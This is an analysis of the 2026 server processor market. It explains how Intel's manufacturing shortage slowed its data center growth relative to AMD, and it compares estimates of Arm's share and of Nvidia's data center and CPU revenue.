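Intel's data center revenue grew more slowly than AMD's in the first quarter of 2026 mainly because Intel couldn't make enough server processors. It shipped fewer than a year earlier, although customers wanted more and were paying higher prices. Some buyers also preferred AMD's EPYC chips, but it is hard to tell how many, because the sales figures don't separate them from customers who bought EPYC because Intel had no Xeons to sell.

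### Fewer processors at higher prices

Intel (2026) reported in its quarterly filing that it sold 5% fewer server processors than a year earlier, but at a 27% higher average price. Together, the two changes raised its server revenue by about a fifth, or $696 million. Other DCAI products, mainly for networking customers, added $230 million.

AMD, by contrast, grew its server business mainly by shipping more processors. Its shipments rose about 34%, while its average price rose only about 12%. EPYC revenue therefore grew faster than Xeon revenue entirely because of the number of chips shipped. Mercury Research had estimated that Intel's server shipments were flat, not down 5%, but it also counts processors for networking equipment, some of which Intel may record under other products.

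The missing volume was large enough to affect which company led. The two companies' combined server shipments rose about 10%. If Intel's had risen as much, at the same average price, DCAI's revenue would have been about $5.7 billion, nearly level with AMD's $5.8 billion. The revenue gain would probably have been smaller than that, because the shortage itself helped Intel charge more.

Intel attributed the higher average price to a shift toward higher-end products and to price increases, which it made partly to cover rising costs. That shift also lowers the number of units sold, because customers need fewer processors when each has more cores. Some of the 5% decline in units may therefore reflect larger processors rather than a smaller output of silicon.

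### Intel's account of the shortage

Intel had been reporting a shortage for six months by then. In October 2025, its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said "capacity constraints" had limited third-quarter sales of both data center and PC chips, according to CRN Asia's *Intel warns of CPU shortage*. The constraints affected Intel 10 and Intel 7, two closely related older manufacturing processes. Zinsner also said there were shortages in nearly all of Intel's business. In January 2026, Intel told investors that limited supply had held back its fourth-quarter sales too.

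In April, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that demand exceeded supply in every Intel business, especially for Xeon. Zinsner added that supply in the first quarter was the lowest it would be all year (Intel, *INTC Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). When an analyst asked how much demand Intel was failing to meet, he said only that the number "starts with a 'b,'" which presumably meant at least a billion dollars.

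AMD's lead was $723 million, so another billion dollars of Xeon sales would have put Intel ahead. But Zinsner's answer covered the whole company, and PC chips were scarce as well. To match AMD's 57% growth, DCAI would have needed about $1.4 billion more revenue, so even the full billion would not have been enough.

Intel eased the shortage of server chips by making fewer PC chips. Its fifth-generation Xeons and many of its PC processors use the Intel 7 process, so the same factory equipment can make either. Intel was still moving capacity from PC to data center chips in early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel stock jumps 28 percent*. Its PC processor volume fell 13% that quarter, and Intel said it could not meet demand for those chips either. Without the shift, server volume would presumably have fallen by more than 5%.

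Intel grew more slowly partly because it had prepared for a much weaker server market than the one it got. Zinsner said in April that six months earlier, the company had expected only that the industry's server shipments would rise instead of fall.

### Why supply grows slowly

A wafer for a modern processor goes through many hundreds of steps, which usually take three months or more, and packaging and testing add weeks. A wafer that Intel started in January 2026 could hardly become finished Xeons before the quarter ended in March. Intel's supply that quarter therefore depended largely on its decisions in 2025.

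The table lists the main ways to add supply, roughly in order of speed. The last two examples come from *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

| Way to add supply | Typical delay | Intel's example |
|---|---|---|
| Sell old stock | Weeks | Sold shelved and lower-grade chips in early 2026 |
| Improve yield and processing speed | Months, gradually | Main source of extra output in early 2026 |
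| Start more wafers | Three months or more | Increased starts on Intel 7, Intel 3 and 18A during 2026 |
| Convert equipment to another process | About a year | Moving part of its Oregon capacity from 18A to Intel 3, for output in the second half of 2027 |
| Expand a factory | More than a year | Adding Intel 3 capacity in Ireland by the end of 2027 |

If the proportion of good chips rises from 60% to 66%, a fab gets 10% more good chips from the same wafers, with no new equipment. Faster processing mostly gives a one-time increase in output. If a fab starts 1,000 wafers a week and engineers cut processing time from 15 weeks to 13, 2,000 wafers come out early, but afterward the fab again finishes 1,000 a week unless it also starts more.

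Larger increases in production need more equipment. Intel planned to spend about 25% more on manufacturing tools in 2026 than in 2025, and less on buildings because it already had empty factory space. By July it had raised its total investment plan for the year to more than $20 billion and was hurrying to place tool orders, according to Intel's *Comments from CEO Lip-Bu Tan and CFO Dave Zinsner* (2026).

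Every processor also needs a substrate to connect its dies, and Intel's substrate suppliers were short of capacity too. In its second-quarter filing, Intel (2026) warned that shortages of substrates, memory and other parts would last into 2027.

Intel had especially little reason to expand its Intel 7 process. Newer models were already replacing the Xeons made with it, so equipment ordered in 2025 might have arrived as demand for those chips began to shrink. Intel 7 also relies on multipatterning, which ties up equipment for longer because it requires repeated exposures. Intel 3 and 18A use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength and needs fewer exposures. Intel planned to start more wafers on all three processes in 2026, with larger increases on the two that use EUV.

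Intel makes its Intel 7 chips partly in Israel. After the US and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, Intel warned investors that it had no insurance against business interruptions caused by war. It described damage to the Israeli factory as a possibility, not as a cause of the first-quarter shortage.

### AMD's supply was tight too

AMD doesn't disclose how much of TSMC's capacity it has. On its May 2026 call, AMD acknowledged "tightness in the supply chain" and said it was working with suppliers to increase wafer production and packaging. In its release the same day, AMD predicted faster server growth "as we scale supply to meet demand", which implies supply was limiting its sales too. But its chief executive, Lisa Su, was confident that AMD could exceed the growth it had forecast.

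AMD's supply was at least growing, and it was still shipping many fourth-generation EPYC processors as well as the newer fifth generation. Its inventory across all products stayed at roughly $8 billion during the quarter, so it doesn't seem to have met the demand by selling off existing stock.

AMD could also move silicon from PCs to servers, because some of its desktop processors use the same kind of core die as EPYC. C.J. Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, assumed on the call that AMD was doing this. Su answered the rest of his question but didn't confirm or deny the assumption.

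Since both companies were short of chips, strong demand for Xeon doesn't prove that buyers preferred it. Some of Intel's customers may have wanted EPYC and been unable to get enough.

### What happened when Intel could ship more?

Intel's sales over the next two quarters offer a partial test of the cause. If Intel had mainly lacked chips, it should have been able to sell additional Xeons at good prices. If buyers had turned away from Xeon, Intel would have had to cut prices or keep unsold stock.

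The table compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, except in the last row. Intel's filings give its volume and price for the first two quarters. The third-quarter figures are estimates based on Jon Peddie Research's shipment totals, Mercury's market shares and DCAI's revenue.

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's server volume | −5% | +9% | about +10% |
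| Intel's average server price | +27% | +48% | about +60% |
| DCAI revenue | +22% | +59% | +78% |
| AMD's server volume | about +34% | about +52% | about +58% |
| AMD's gain in unit share since the previous quarter | 3.2 points | 1.3 points | 1.0 point |

In the second quarter, Intel sold more processors at much higher average prices, as one would expect if limited supply had been holding it back. Its server revenue growth rose to 61%, from 20% in the first quarter, and volume and price contributed about equally to the improvement. Most of the price increase came from customers buying more expensive models. Futurum Group's *Intel Q2 FY 2026* (2026) also describes supply as the limit on Intel's immediate growth.

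Supply explains the third quarter less well. Intel's volume growth hardly changed, so nearly all of the further acceleration came from higher revenue per processor. A larger supply of silicon could still have contributed, because processors with more cores need more of it. But Intel shipping more chips doesn't explain the whole rise from 22% to 78%.

The timing of AMD's gains is stronger evidence that the shortage mattered. AMD's unit share rose by 0.6 points between the first and third quarters of 2025. It then rose by 2.2 points in the fourth quarter, after Intel began reporting shortages, and by 3.2 points in the first quarter of 2026, when Intel's supply was at its lowest. The gains became smaller as Intel's supply recovered. AMD was also increasing sales of its fifth-generation EPYC over those months, which may explain some of the acceleration.

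But AMD kept gaining share after Intel's shipments started to grow again, and it had reached 25% of the market by the end of 2024, before this shortage began. Buyers evidently had other reasons to choose EPYC. One appears to be simultaneous multithreading, which lets one core work on two streams of instructions at once. EPYC cores already have it, and Tan said in April that a future Xeon, code-named Coral Rapids, would have it "so we can compete effectively with AMD". When an analyst asked whether Intel was gaining share from AMD, Tan described strong demand and Intel's future products but didn't say that Intel was.

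AMD's continued gains could also come from better supply. TSMC made enough additional chips for AMD to increase its server shipments by more than half, while Intel increased its own by about a tenth. Even customers with no preference between the two companies would have bought more from AMD.

Sales effort may also have mattered. A senior executive at an American company that builds systems with both brands told Martin that Intel had neglected such partners for a while, and that AMD had been getting more of his attention. By August 2026 he noticed more effort from Intel. Alexey Stolyar, the server builder's technology chief who had commented on AMD's rise in 2021, complained that Intel, AMD and Nvidia were all chasing large deals and giving smaller sellers less attention, in an interview reported in *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (Martin, 2026).

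Separating customer preference from shortage would require knowing which orders Intel and AMD each turned down and what those customers bought instead, which neither company publishes. Shortage can also lead to preference, since a customer that tests EPYC only because it can't get Xeons may decide to keep buying it. The shortage probably explains most of Intel's weak volume in the first quarter of 2026, but it explains much less of AMD's rise over the preceding years.

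### What do the companies expect?

Intel has repeatedly extended its estimate of how long the shortage will last. In April 2026 it expected its server supply to stay short through the end of the year, and in July it expected industry shortages to continue into 2027. By October it thought they could last into 2028, according to AlphaSense's *Intel Corp Earnings* (2026), a summary of Intel's third-quarter call.

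In its third-quarter release, Intel (2026) named more Xeon supply as its "immediate priority". Tan was "disappointed" that Intel could not meet demand that quarter, Martin (2026) reported in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*. The weak PC market gives Intel a chance to catch up, since the Oregon capacity it is converting to Intel 3 would otherwise have made PC processors. In *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*, an analysis for Jon Peddie Research, Blackwood (2026) wants to see sustained server shipments and a larger supply without excess inventory.

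Intel has some assurance that it can sell the extra chips. Most of its long-term supply agreements run for three to five years and set volumes and prices. In the second quarter of 2026, it also launched Clearwater Forest, its first server processor made with 18A. Diamond Rapids, which Oracle plans to offer in its cloud, is due next, followed by Coral Rapids.

AMD's next generation of EPYC processors, the sixth, is Venice, which TSMC will make with a 2-nanometer process. In May, AMD said that it planned to launch Venice later in 2026 and that more customers were already testing and preparing systems for it than for any earlier EPYC generation at the same stage. One version, Verano, is meant for AI systems. AMD also claims that Venice will widen its performance lead over Xeon, but it made that claim before launching the product.

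AMD expects its server revenue to double in 2027 and its total revenue to grow by more than 80%, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). Its short-term forecasts have been reliable. In May it predicted server growth of more than 70% for the second quarter, and the result was about 73%. A forecast for a whole year is much less certain, especially when it depends on suppliers that are already struggling to meet demand.

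AlphaSense reports that Intel expects the industry's server processor shipments to grow by more than 30% in both 2026 and 2027, which gives some idea of what doubling would take. The 2026 figure looks high. Mercury and Jon Peddie Research estimated growth of about 10%, 20% and 23% in the first three quarters, so shipments would have to grow by about two thirds in the fourth for the year to reach 30%. Intel may be counting the market differently.

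Suppose the market grows 30% in 2027 and AMD's average price rises 27%, as it did in the year to the third quarter of 2026. To double its server revenue, AMD would have to ship about 57% more processors, which would raise its unit share from about 35% to 42%. If its average price rose only 12%, as in early 2026, it would have to ship 79% more, and its share would rise to about 48%.

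## How large are Arm and Nvidia beside AMD and Intel?

Comparing only AMD with Intel leaves out Nvidia and processors that use the Arm instruction set. Nvidia's data center revenue in early 2026 was almost seven times AMD's and Intel's combined. Arm processors made up about 13% of server CPUs shipped, according to Mercury Research, and other estimates are higher.

### Who makes Arm server CPUs?

Arm, the British company that developed the instruction set, mainly sells designs. Chip companies pay it a license fee when they sign a contract and a royalty on each chip they ship, as Toyo Keizai's *半導体設計のアームはライセンス収入5割増* (2026) explains. AMD and Intel don't license x86 to newcomers this way, so a company that wants its own server CPU usually uses Arm's instruction set.

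Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own Arm CPUs, called Graviton, Axion and Cobalt, which they install in their data centers and rent out as cloud instances. Nvidia sells Arm CPUs called Grace and Vera. It shipped Grace inside GPU systems, and in May 2026 it began offering the newer Vera separately, with CoreWeave, Oracle and ByteDance as the first customers, according to FactSet (2026). Arm has also started selling a server processor, the AGI CPU, and Meta is one of its main customers, according to Counterpoint Research's *Arm-based CPUs to Capture 90% of AI ASIC Server CPU Market* (2026). By November, Arm expected sales of up to $2 billion from its own chips.

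The hyperscalers' in-house chips, such as Microsoft's Cobalt, don't appear in any seller's CPU revenue. Microsoft pays for the Cobalt's manufacture and for Arm's technology, but nobody sells it a finished CPU, as AMD does when Microsoft puts an EPYC in a server. Microsoft then sells its customers a cloud service, not the chip.

Suppose a cloud company buys 100,000 x86 processors a quarter from AMD and Intel at $2,000 each, then switches entirely to its own Arm processors. AMD and Intel together lose $200 million in quarterly revenue, and the measured CPU market shrinks by that amount, although the company runs as many processors as before. If it had bought from the two in proportion to their market shares, those shares wouldn't change. AMD or Intel can therefore gain x86 share while both lose business to Arm.

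### How many server CPUs are Arm?

Mercury estimated Arm's share of server CPU shipments at 13.2% in the first quarter of 2026 (Techzine, *AMD gains ground in servers thanks to AI boom*) and a record 13.6% in the second (Cnews.cz, *Intel dál ztrácí tržní podíl ve prospěch AMD*, 2026). Mercury's Dean McCarron told CRN that the estimate covers every supplier, including Nvidia, Ampere Computing and the three hyperscalers. The estimate counts units, so it can include chips that are never sold.

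Mercury's Arm figures are less certain than its x86 ones. In 2025, CRN's *‘Surge’ In Nvidia Grace CPUs Contributes To Record Arm Market Share Estimate* reported an Arm share of 13.2% for the first quarter of that year, the same as Mercury's figure for the first quarter of 2026. But Mercury has since reported that Arm server shipments nearly doubled between those quarters while x86 shipments rose only about 10%, so Arm's share must have risen. The 2026 share and these growth rates imply a share of about 8% for early 2025, which suggests that Mercury later cut its original estimate by about five percentage points.

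The newer figures may be too low. Jon Peddie Research counted 7.83 million x86 server processors in the second quarter of 2026, so an Arm share of 13.6% would mean about 1.2 million Arm processors. McCarron expects Nvidia to ship four million CPUs this year, an average of one million a quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue*. That would leave about 200,000 for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and everyone else. Nvidia probably shipped fewer than its average in the second quarter, before Vera reached volume production, but the remainder still looks small for three of the world's largest cloud companies.

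Other firms put Arm's share higher. TrendForce's *AI Inference Era* puts Arm above 20% of server CPUs for the first time in 2026. Dell'Oro Group estimated that a quarter of all servers ran on Arm in the second quarter of 2025, up from 15% a year earlier, according to ITdaily's *Arm Captures Quarter of Server Market Thanks to Nvidia’s AI Racks*. For all of 2025, Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Center CPU Dominance Is Shifting To AMD And Arm* counted about 22 million x86 processors, 2.5 million Grace CPUs and perhaps a million other Arm chips from hyperscalers, which gives Arm about 14%.

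The market research firm IDC measures spending on whole servers, and its figures are far higher. Servers without x86 processors brought in $58.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 47.9% of all server revenue, according to *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion in the First Quarter* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). Arm servers made up more than 95% of that, or more than 45% of all server revenue. Most of the remaining non-x86 revenue presumably came from IBM's mainframes and Power systems.

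Most of the money paid for GPUs, so this doesn't mean that Arm had 45% of CPU revenue. Nvidia's NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs, sells for up to $6.5 million. Tom's Hardware calculates that this would buy 433 ordinary two-processor servers at $15,000 each. A sale of 36 Grace CPUs can therefore add as much revenue to IDC's figures as a sale of 866 x86 processors.

Arm servers with accelerators brought in $53.0 billion and x86 servers with accelerators $34.6 billion, according to IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026). Subtracting these amounts from the totals for non-x86 and x86 servers leaves about $6 billion and $29 billion, respectively, for servers without accelerators. By this rough calculation, which combines two IDC datasets, non-x86 servers had only about 16% of the revenue from servers without accelerators.

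| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Arm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury Research | Q1 2026 | Server CPUs shipped | 13.2% |
| Mercury Research | Q2 2026 | Server CPUs shipped | 13.6% |
| TrendForce | 2026 | Server CPUs | Over 20% |
| Dell'Oro Group | Q2 2025 | Servers | 25% |
| IDC | Q1 2026 | Spending on whole servers, including GPUs | Over 45% |

Non-x86 servers' share of worldwide server revenue fell to 44.8% in the second quarter, according to IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). Non-x86 revenue rose 27% from the previous quarter, but x86 revenue rose 44%.

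### AMD's and Intel's shares with Arm included

AMD's 33.2% and Intel's 66.8% of server units in the first quarter of 2026 are shares of x86 processors only. Mercury estimates that 13.2% of all server CPUs were Arm and 86.8% were x86. On that estimate, AMD's share of all server CPUs was 28.8% (33.2% of 86.8%) and Intel's was 58.0%. If Arm's share was 20%, AMD had 26.6% and Intel 53.4%.

If Arm had about 8% of all server CPUs in early 2025, AMD had about 25% and Intel about 67%. Over the year, Intel's share fell by about nine points, while Arm's rose by between five and six and AMD's by almost four. On these figures, Arm took more of the market from Intel than AMD did, though this depends on the 8% figure, which is uncertain.

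Some press reports mixed AMD's share of x86 server revenue with unit shares that apparently include Arm. TweakTown's *AMD EPYC dominates the server market with a record 46.2% revenue share* gave AMD 27.4% of units. WhatPSU's *AMD Achieves Record Server CPU Market Share in Q1 2026* gave the same figure and put Intel at 54.9%, which leaves 17.7% for other suppliers. Comparing the 46.2% revenue share with the 27.4% unit share makes AMD's processors look more expensive, relative to the rest of the market, than they were.

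### Why choose Arm, and why stay with x86?

A hyperscaler that designs its own CPU avoids paying AMD's or Intel's profit, which was about 30% of revenue in each company's data center segment in early 2026. But it must pay for the design. If the design cost $500 million and each chip saved $1,000, the hyperscaler would need to install 500,000 chips to break even, and few companies need that many.

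It also gains control of the design, so it can leave out features its own programs don't use or match the CPU to its accelerators. Nvidia's Vera CPU, for example, shares memory with Nvidia's GPUs over a fast direct link. Counterpoint expects Arm chips to take 90% of the CPU market in servers built around custom AI chips by 2029.

Lower power use is another possible advantage. On its May 2026 earnings call, Nvidia promised that Vera would deliver up to twice the performance per watt of x86 alternatives and up to 1.5 times the performance per core. In a test Nvidia published in November, Vera was 1.9 times as fast as x86 systems at simulating airflow around a motorcycle, with 2.4 times the performance per watt, according to TecAdmin's *NVIDIA Vera CPU Platform* (2026). For a weather model, Nvidia projected 1.6 times the performance and twice the energy efficiency.

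Nvidia ran the test itself, and the weather figures are projections. Both programs also benefit more than most from fast memory, which Vera has, so a company that runs web servers or databases can't assume a similar gain.

A chip with much faster cores isn't necessarily faster overall, because it may have fewer of them. Vera has 88 cores, fewer than AMD's and Intel's top models, as TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* points out. If each did 1.5 times the work of an x86 core, Vera would match about 132 x86 cores, roughly the number in the top Xeon 6 but well below the 192 in AMD's largest EPYC. This estimate is rough because the EPYC's compact cores may be slower than those Nvidia used for its comparison.

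Existing software is the main reason to stay with x86. Hyperscalers can recompile programs they wrote themselves, but an ordinary business often depends on programs from other companies and must wait for Arm versions. It also can't buy Graviton, Axion or Cobalt chips for its own servers, while nearly every server maker sells EPYC and Xeon machines.

The shortage of x86 processors has weakened that last advantage. According to UDN's *研調：2026年第3季全球伺服器出貨季減0.8%* (2026), DIGITIMES expected the large American cloud companies to buy 13% more servers in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third, despite the shortage, because new Arm models were arriving in volume. But Arm servers can face supply limits too. TSMC makes both Vera and AMD's 192-core EPYC with 3-nanometer processes, and DIGITIMES reported supply problems for Nvidia's newest systems.

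Many buyers of Arm CPUs get them as part of systems they order for the GPUs. An NVL72, for example, includes 36 Grace CPUs. Mercury names these systems as a major cause of Arm's growth, so that growth is only weak evidence that customers prefer Arm for general server work.

### Nvidia's data center revenue

Nvidia (2026) reported data center revenue of $75.2 billion for its quarter ending April 26, 2026, up 92% from a year earlier. AMD's and Intel's data center segments together took in $10.8 billion in their first quarter, less than the $14.8 billion Nvidia took in from networking products alone. AMD led Intel by $723 million, which is less than Nvidia's average daily data center revenue.

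Nvidia's quarter ended four weeks after AMD's and Intel's, which slightly exaggerates the difference because Nvidia's sales were growing quickly. Adding nine weeks at that quarter's average rate to four weeks at the previous quarter's gives Nvidia about $71 billion for the same period, still 6.6 times AMD and Intel's combined total.

The table shows data center revenue in billions of dollars, without that adjustment. Nvidia's second and third figures cover the quarters ending July 26 and October 25. The last comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

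| Quarter | Nvidia | AMD | Intel | Nvidia ÷ AMD and Intel combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 75.2 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| Q2 2026 | 89.0 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Q3 2026 | 107.6 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 6.8 |

The ratio of Nvidia's data center revenue to AMD's and Intel's combined hardly changed during 2026, so the two together grew about as fast as Nvidia. Two years earlier, when AMD first passed Intel on the figures published then, PC Gamer (2024) put Nvidia's data center revenue at $26.3 billion, almost four times AMD's and Intel's combined.

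Most of the difference comes from accelerators. AMD's data center products other than server CPUs brought in roughly $2.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Nvidia's data center revenue was more than 30 times that.

### How much of it comes from CPUs?

Nvidia doesn't report CPU revenue separately in its quarterly results. On the May earnings call, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company had "visibility to nearly $20 billion in total CPU revenue this year" (*Q1 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Averaged over the fiscal year, which ends in late January 2027, that is about $5 billion a quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, Intel's server revenue was about $4.1 billion and AMD's was perhaps $3.5 billion.

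Nvidia gave conflicting accounts of what the $20 billion included. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, said on the call that it covered only CPUs sold on their own, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Analyst says Nvidia poised to capture two-thirds of the x86 server CPU* (2026) reports that Nvidia later clarified that it also covered CPUs inside its GPU systems. The later account is more plausible because McCarron expects Nvidia to ship four million CPUs, nearly all of them in GPU systems, which would bring in about $20 billion at Morgan Stanley's price of about $5,000 per Vera.

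But the revenue from a CPU inside a GPU system depends on how Nvidia divides the system's price. At $5,000 each, the 36 CPUs in an NVL72 would account for $180,000, less than 3% of a $6.5 million rack. If Nvidia valued them at $10,000 each, its CPU revenue from the rack would double without the customer paying any more.

Taken at face value, Nvidia's $20 billion would put it about level with Intel in server CPU revenue. Sales of x86 server CPUs were running at about $36 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. AMD had 44.5% of that revenue, according to the Mercury figures in Cnews.cz. That gives AMD about $16 billion a year and Intel about $20 billion. With Nvidia's $20 billion included, AMD's share falls to about 29%, and Intel and Nvidia have about 36% each. These shares exclude the hyperscalers' own chips.

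Kress said the $20 billion would set Nvidia up to become "the world-leading CPU supplier". Nvidia could soon lead in server CPUs but not in CPUs as a whole, because Intel's PC business alone took in $7.7 billion in the first quarter. In November, Nvidia forecast that its CPU revenue would more than double in its next fiscal year, which ends in January 2028. AMD expects its server revenue to double in 2027, so if both forecasts are right, Nvidia will stay ahead of AMD in server CPU revenue.
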